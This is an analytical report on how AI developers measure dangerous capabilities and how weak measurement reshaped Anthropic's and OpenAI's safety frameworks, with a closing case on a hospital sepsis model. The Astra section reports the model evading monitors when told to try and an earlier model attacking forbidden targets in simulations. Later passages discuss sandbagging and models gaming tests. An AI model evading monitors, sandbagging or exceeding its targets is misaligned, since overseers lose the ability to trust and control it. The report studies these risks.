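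By 1 September OpenAI had concluded from testing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it produced an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

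It took less than four weeks to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer because a hacking test can include a real attack. If the attack works on an up-to-date browser in a laboratory, there is little room for dispute. Biologists cannot test a weapon in the same way. The hacking result still required some judgement, since the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few.

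OpenAI released Astra on 3 September even though tests had ruled the danger in. The decision to release it depended instead on tests of the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

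### A survey of sixteen people

Tests of hacking give unusually clear results. Anthropic also tracks whether its models could automate scientific research, above all research on AI itself, because that could make progress too fast for people to manage. In 2025 it relied partly on programming tasks, including one in which the model had to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic had decided in advance that a model succeeding in fewer than 20 per cent of trials could not do several hours of software engineering on its own. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, or 33 per cent, so the company declared the task saturated and stopped using it to rule the ability out. Scores on harder tests were still low, and the results of a survey of Anthropic's researchers were consistent with those scores.

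By the following February, most of the harder tests had saturated as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk from automated research as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

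Eleven of the 16 answered that this was unlikely. The other five did not say so at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

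METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence inadequate to establish it. Its most damaging criticism was that the lowest answer option in Anthropic's employee survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen it while privately putting the chance at 40 per cent, which is not very low. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed stricter treatment, and one table covered abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with the people whose answers were alarming. METR had no reason to suspect pressure, but even without it, checking only those answers could only lower the estimate of risk.

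METR also objected that Anthropic was asking about full automation, a problem that a better survey would not have fixed. AI progress could accelerate dramatically if models did all the engineering and ran all the experiments, even with people still choosing the direction.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. In a companion review of sabotage risk, METR (2026) likewise said it would have been less confident had there not been several weeks of public use without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but like the record of self-driving cars already on the roads, it came too late to inform the decision to release it.

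METR prepared a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. Those corrections would make the account of the survey accurate without making the survey itself any stronger. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 per cent. It also suggested tracking indicators that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently AI developers use computing power.

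Staff opinion still has some value, because people who work with a model every day see mistakes that no benchmark records. But the process was slow for something so informal. METR began its review in early March and published it in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the survey nor the review covered.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) uses its position inside an organisation to do serious damage, for example by corrupting safety research. In February 2026 it called this risk "very low but not negligible". For Mythos Preview in April, it kept the rating at very low but noted that the risk was higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*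 (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed and often critical commentary, sets out the argument behind the August rating. Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds: misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It then breaks each kind into factors:

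$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance that this kind of misalignment occurs, $H_i$ is the harm expected if it does, and $U_i$ is the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The formula is true by definition, as thezvi remarks, but its inputs are hard to measure. Anthropic mostly estimates them in words, judging for example that unknown, widespread misalignment is very unlikely. Many of these judgements depend on the claim that current models are bad at acting covertly. The evidence for this comes largely from tests, which a covert model could game.

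According to thezvi, Anthropic thought that its claims taken together supported a rating of "very low", and chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. That is a sound way to reason. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. The overall figure is

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% \approx 0.6\%$$

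Nearly all of the risk in this invented example comes from the possibility that the developer's reasoning is wrong. A developer that becomes less sure of its reasoning should therefore raise its risk estimate, even if it has learned nothing new about the model.

Words make a coarse scale for risk. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research "very low" in its summary table and "low" elsewhere. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card whose summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low". Seven weeks later, the company deliberately moved the rating between the same two words. It's also hard to see what the new rating changed. Axios reports that Anthropic had no plan to release its most powerful internal model but was not slowing development broadly. On automated research, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds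 that the company kept its rating but with noticeably less confidence, because its best tests had saturated.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Instead of asking people what they think a model could do, researchers can watch people use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt, a randomised trial that the research group Active Site began a month after Anthropic released Opus 4. Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, to learn techniques involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

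Nobody taught the participants any biology. They received goals but no instructions, had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The three most important of the five tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

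Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. These figures suggest that AI made no difference or slightly reduced success, but nine successes in total are too few to be sure. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

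Other measures favoured AI. In the AI group 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is also consistent with AI having no effect. They chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

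The trial was too small because the work was harder than anyone expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The standard formula gives a rough idea of how many people it would have needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from $p_1 = 6.6$ per cent to $p_2 = 13.2$ per cent, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each group would need

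$$n \approx (1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 250$$

people, more than three times as many as took part.

A larger trial would still have left some uncertainty. Many participants made poor use of the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to use a model better than these volunteers did. But an attacker would also face obstacles that the trial left out, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

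It also conflicts with evidence from computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and found substantial uplift. Both results can be right, because a model may be very good at helping someone answer a hard question and much less good at helping them keep cells free of contamination.

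The trial did shift opinion. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's predictions. The trial also provided a baseline for what novices can do unaided, and fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform their performance. But Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could "significantly assist" such people, and an effect somewhere between slightly harmful and 2.6-fold is too uncertain to settle that. The results also came nine months after Anthropic needed them.

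### What each response costs

The table compares the three responses using these cases.

| Response | What it cost | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Apply safeguards anyway | For Opus 4, moderate computing power and some blocked legitimate requests. For Astra, paused work, a delayed release and monitoring at about 20 per cent of the computing power monitored | Whether the safeguards worked, and whether the model needed even stronger ones |
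| Rely on expert judgement | Very little money or time for a survey of 16 people, but two months for an outside review | Whether the experts were right, and whether their employer's interests affected the answer |
| Gather better evidence | $1.9 million, and over a year of work by a team of four | What newer models and more skilled users could do |

Time is a bigger obstacle to the third response than money. METR's post estimates that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million to create, more than the laboratory trial. But developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and they launched four leading models while the trial was running. The post therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using them to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. In the meantime, developers would accept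 some extra risk and could tighten the safeguards if a trial showed more danger than expected. That works only for releases a company can reverse, which excludes publishing a model's weights.

Of the three responses, only applying safeguards anyway protects people before developers know whether the danger is real, and only if the safeguards work. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers had a gap that the company had failed to notice for eleven months.

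Precautions also burden customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking. It initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so defenders who could have used them to find and fix flaws had to wait. The limit also delayed OpenAI's sales of AI for cyber defence, which Fortune (2026) reports the company regards as a critical source of revenue.

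### When precaution stops being affordable

"We cannot rule it out" means that the chance of danger is not negligible, but not necessarily that it is high. How much a developer should spend on precaution depends on how high it is. In the earlier invented example, with 100 million dollars of harm at stake, a safeguard was worth buying if the chance of danger exceeded the safeguard's price divided by 100 million dollars. Suppose that after all its tests, the developer can say only that the chance is between 2 and 30 per cent.

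- **A filter costing 1 million** is worth having if the chance is above 1 per cent, so the developer should install it without further testing.
- **A delay costing 50 million** is worth it only above 50 per cent, so the developer should not choose it on this evidence.
- **Restrictions costing 10 million** are worth it above 10 per cent, and here the developer really does need to know more.

If the harm were 10 billion dollars instead of 100 million, all three would be worth buying at a 2 per cent chance. This is why developers are most willing to act on weak evidence about weapons and large-scale hacking. But the same reasoning can be taken too far, since a large enough harm would justify almost any expense on almost no evidence.

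The burden of a precaution also depends on how long the doubt lasts. OpenAI could hold back its largest training run partly because the wait was short. It restarted the run on 28 August, after meeting its new security requirements, and had its answer about Astra a few days later. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 were also provisional, and the company reserved the right to remove them if the model turned out not to need them. Nine months later it was applying the same level of protection to Opus 4.6, and the laboratory trial had given it no clear reason to stop. Such prolonged doubt hardly matters when the precaution is a classifier that uses moderate computing power, but a developer that halted training until somebody settled the biological question would still be waiting.

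METR's post argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because the classifiers took months to develop and practice helps them block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic could release Opus 4 at level 3 because it had level 3 safeguards and was willing to say that the model did not need level 4. But a developer that cannot rule out the need for the next level, and has no safeguards ready for it, has no easy precaution left.

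## How has weak measurement changed companies' safety commitments?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and release if a model needed safeguards that the company did not have, and to waiting until they were ready. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in February 2026, citing weak tests as one of its reasons.

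### What the promise was for

Anthropic (2026) says it hoped the if-then commitments would push its staff to build safeguards in time, since a model could not launch without them. It also hoped that competitors might copy the policy and that governments might turn it into law. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself, and it hoped its test results would then help persuade other companies and governments to act too. It already suspected that no company could build the safeguards for the most capable models alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time such models arrived.

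Anthropic's safety framework needed a test that outsiders would find conclusive only for its aim of persuading people. The framework put pressure on the company itself without such a test, since Anthropic had its classifiers ready for Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish similar documents.

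The promise also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's footnotes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened the clause, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many readers still took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

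### The testing rules gave way first

Anthropic began loosening its rules on testing well before it dropped the promise to pause. The original policy required a round of tests every three months and a safety margin wide enough that a model that passed would stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted some shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin, because Anthropic could not confidently predict it with the methods it had. The company judged that none of this had added much risk.

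Version 2.0, released the same month, removed the sixfold margin and doubled the interval to six months. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set the margin precisely.

Weak measurement explains nearly all of that revision. The policy had required something the tests could not provide, so Anthropic loosened the requirement. This was partly reasonable, because a test chosen a year ahead may be saturated by the time it is needed. But an argument leaves more room for judgement than a fixed test does, and the survey of 16 employees shows how little evidence such an argument can rest on.

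By early 2026, Anthropic was having particular trouble with its threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to set out the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. For this reason, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its strongest new models whether or not they crossed the threshold. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

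### What version 3.0 changed

The table draws on Williams and Freund and on the policy itself.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards for later levels | Required of Anthropic, though largely undefined | Mostly recommended to the whole industry |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the whole industry |
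| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the level of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Public account of risk | Reports on particular capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a roadmap of goals |

Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also kept two narrow promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model past the automated-research threshold. The second applies if all its rivals at that level can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same. A company with close and secretive rivals will seldom be sure that either condition holds.

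The Risk Reports are the most useful addition. A system card describes one model, whereas a Risk Report gives Anthropic's judgement of the overall danger, covers some models that the company uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals would create much the same risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that the public cannot assess its conclusions. It has also invited reviews below that threshold.

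The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic does not regard as hard commitments. One was to build an internal red-teaming system at least as good at getting past its classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. This is real progress on a specific problem, but Anthropic itself wrote the goal, tested whether it had been met and marked it as complete.

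Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed the last of them, version 3.4, as current.

### How much of the change does measurement explain?

Anthropic has given several reasons for rewriting its safety commitments. The first in its announcement is that it had expected to see clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but found that a model could come close to one without anyone being sure whether it had crossed. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. This internal uncertainty left the company with little evidence to show governments.

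The other reasons for the change have less to do with tests. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the US federal government was doing little about AI safety. Some of the safeguards were beyond any company's ability. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concludes that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy's introduction names only this last problem as the driver of the change.

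To weigh these reasons, we can imagine removing them one at a time. If Anthropic had had perfect tests, and they had shown that its next model needed protection against the best-resourced states, it could have made a far stronger case to governments. But it still could not have built the protection, and stopping alone would have been just as costly, so it would probably have dropped the promise or used the escape clause. If the tests had stayed as weak as they were but the next level of safeguards had been cheap and ready, Anthropic could have applied those safeguards as a precaution, as it did with Opus 4, and would not have had to drop the promise.

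Weak measurement contributed to the February rewrite but was probably not the main cause. Its largest effect may have been indirect, through politics, since clear evidence of danger might have won more support for regulation. That is uncertain, because governments sometimes ignore clear evidence.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different main reason. He had been pressing for the change since February 2025 and doesn't consider the political situation new. He mainly blames the policy's design, which set out the safeguards that would make the risk low without regard to whether anyone could achieve them, leaving staff who faced an impossible target with no good way to plan. He thinks goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable.

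### The incentive not to declare

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Let $p$ be the chance, in the company's own estimation, that a model has crossed. Let $D$ be what it costs the company to declare this, and $H$ what the company stands to lose if the model has crossed and it says nothing. A company that looks only at its own interests declares when

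$$pH > D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{D}{H}$$

In another example with invented figures, $H$ is 100 million dollars and the chance, based on the evidence, is about 20 per cent. If declaring means installing a filter for 1 million, the company declares, because 20 per cent is well above the filter's 1 per cent of $H$. If declaring means a pause that costs 50 million, or 50 per cent of $H$, the company stays silent, even though the model and the evidence are the same.

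This rule is no worse than the cost comparisons in earlier sections for deciding whether to pause, but it is a bad rule for deciding what to tell the public, because the cost of a pause has no bearing on what the model can do. When a company says "we have not determined that the model crossed the threshold," the public cannot tell whether the company thinks a crossing is unlikely or merely finds a pause expensive. Companies also tend to bear only part of the harm, which lowers $H$ and gives them more reason to stay silent.

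The incentive depends on both weak evidence and serious consequences. If a test showed a 99 per cent chance, the company in the example would declare even if it then had to pause. When the evidence is uncertain, the company has more freedom to choose, and its preference can affect the estimate itself through the wording of a survey question or a decision about which answers to check.

Karnofsky says that, inside Anthropic, he felt enormous pressure to find that its models fell short of the higher thresholds, because declaring that a model had reached one could have badly damaged the company with little benefit to the public. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls as a result. His testimony is valuable evidence of the pressure, but it also supports the change he was arguing for, and people under such pressure are not well placed to judge whether they resisted it.

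Version 3.0 addresses the incentive by making $D$ smaller. A company can be frank about crossing a threshold if declaring it no longer means having to stop. The drawback is that the declaration now obliges the company to do much less.

### Was it the right trade?

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind. It could have left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the risks its rivals were already creating. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in exchange. They prefer the third option because they had never thought a pause likely.

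Williams and Freund still expect the retreat to do some harm. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning. A Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable and then justifies release will not have the same effect. Some people now trust Anthropic's commitments less. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the retreat without the added transparency. Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, and that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should be campaigning harder for it.

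Karnofsky replies to the critics that a rigid promise helps only if the people who made it predicted the future correctly. If they didn't, it can tie a company to expensive measures that do little for safety, and staff start following the letter of the rule rather than its purpose. He also doubts that Anthropic would have alarmed anyone by stopping alone while the evidence remained so unclear. He expects it would have looked deluded and its rivals would have raised more money.

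Both sides have a point, and much depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its word. If the chance of a real pause was close to zero, the company gave up very little by dropping the promise. But a promise can influence people even if they would eventually break it. While this one stood, anyone at Anthropic who wanted to release a dangerous model had to explain why it did not apply. Karnofsky himself credits the policy with forcing departments to cooperate on the classifiers. Nobody could have known in February whether embarrassment over a missed roadmap goal can have the same effect.

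### A threshold crossed by expectation

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months, on automated AI research. The remaining threshold had already proved hard to define. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases where AI helped greatly but overall progress was steady or slowing. The final wording compares the current pace with both the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI and the pace it would otherwise expect. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that progress is likely to speed up further.

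In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of $3 \times 3 = 9$. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of $9^2 = 81$.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In Anthropic's example, that factor would produce a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. It is doubtful that anyone can measure AI progress finely enough to tell those apart, and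 METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the review, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She based this on the review's finding that progress between October 2025 and October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the year before.

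Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share prospectus that the threshold had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both judgements can be true, because the system card assesses a single model while the declaration concerns where the research is heading.

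Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements lag. By the time benchmarks show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is months old. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test, and Anthropic has not disclosed which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

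This is some evidence that a company makes such a declaration more readily when it has milder consequences. Under the old policy, a finding of this kind could have led to a pause, and Anthropic might well have waited for firmer proof. But Anthropic also faced other pressures. METR had just published its doubts, and companies that mislead investors in a prospectus can face legal penalties. It is also unclear what the declaration changes. Outside review is compulsory for reports on models that have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic has not yet identified such a model. The safeguards it plans at this level include detailed logs of its AI development, research into much stronger security and systematic tests of alignment, but they do not include a pause.

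On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause covers release, whereas the 2023 promise also covered development. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable and presents the company's steps as voluntary. So a company can pause without having promised to, which counts against the gloomier reactions to version 3.0, but it can also resume whenever it likes.

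### Risks that OpenAI does not track

OpenAI responded to weak measurement differently, by making measurability a condition for some of its commitments. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets thresholds and requires safeguards only for "tracked" categories of risk. To be tracked, a risk must involve harm that is plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified.

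Risks that fall short of these conditions can become "research categories". In 2025 these included sandbagging, models that undermine safeguards, models that copy themselves and survive without human help, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI studies these risks and may promote them later, but until then no threshold requires it to take any specific action.

There is a decent argument for the measurability condition, because a threshold that nobody can test for is an empty promise, and Anthropic ran into trouble by making one. But the condition makes protection depend on progress in testing, and the difficulty of testing for a danger does not make it smaller. Sandbagging, which has no threshold, could undermine the thresholds for the tracked risks, because a model that deliberately fails tests could make those risks look low. The condition also gives companies an incentive not to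 develop good tests, since without a good test for a danger they never take on the obligations that would come with tracking it.

Measurability does not explain everything that companies leave out. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed, without explanation, nuclear and radiological risks and a reference to hacking as an ability being assessed. Tests give clearer results for hacking than for any other danger. Six months later, OpenAI was restricting work on Astra because of the danger of hacking.

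### Twelve frameworks, scored

These two policies are among the more developed ones. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria derived from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, with a median of 18. Even a framework that combined the best practices found across all 12 would have scored only about 50 per cent.

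The scores measure what companies had written down, so an 18 per cent score does not mean that a company does 18 per cent of what safety requires. A company with careful staff would score badly if its document was vague, and a company would score well if it had a strong document that everybody ignored. Another team might also have chosen or weighted the criteria differently, and an industry only a few years old was unlikely to match aviation.

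The gaps are still informative, because weak tests don't explain many of them. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would stop development, or search systematically for unknown risks. Before it had tested anything, the chatbot company in the first section set its limit of two injuries a year. Poor measurement makes it hard to know whether a company is within its limit, but it doesn't justify failing to set one.

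### Would common thresholds help?

If every developer used the same thresholds, a cautious company would have less reason to fear that its rivals were working to a lower standard, and outsiders could compare companies' findings. Anterola and colleagues' *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common thresholds and tries to base them on estimates of the harm that AI adds, but the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any estimate. Common thresholds do little to help if companies can't measure whether they have reached them.

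A common threshold also needs somebody other than the developer to apply it, or each company will face the same temptation not to declare that it has been crossed. Anthropic acknowledges this in its recommendations to the industry and suggests that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of AI development. A speed limit would apply to every developer, which would address companies' fear of falling behind. But legislators would have to define the speed of AI progress, and Anthropic has rewritten its own definition twice since February.

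## What happens when a measurement misleads, or a test itself does harm?

Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it released the model with extra safeguards. People who trust a wrong measurement see no reason to take such precautions or to check the measurement again, so they may rely on it for years.

### An alarm that hospitals had not tested

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in deaths. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record-keeping software, released a model that read patients' records and warned staff when sepsis looked likely. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary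 Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients.

The usual measure of these models is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

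In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent check of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used records to identify sepsis in 2,552 of 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, then looked at the scores the model had given beforehand. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. About one in eight alarms (843) were correct. The model caught only 183 sepsis cases that doctors had not treated promptly.

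Epic's own tests may have hidden the problem. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so some of its predictions were for patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. Epic had also compared the scores with a non-clinical definition of sepsis. The model did better in some places than in others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside checks of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not have known where in that range the model would fall without checking it on its own patients.

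Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the first version in all four, but the results still varied a good deal:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm setting that catches 60 per cent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
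| Share of alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and a score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. MetroHealth had the best AUC, yet its alarms were correct less often than Oregon's, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients and a larger share of them could trigger false alarms. The last row covers patients who already met the definition of sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. Epic advises ignoring the model's scores for such patients, so the AUCs don't measure how well it detects some of the fastest cases.

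As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital run its own check. A large hospital can do this for sepsis because it sees hundreds of cases a year and can count them, but a company checking whether its filter stops bioweapon makers does not have that many cases to count.

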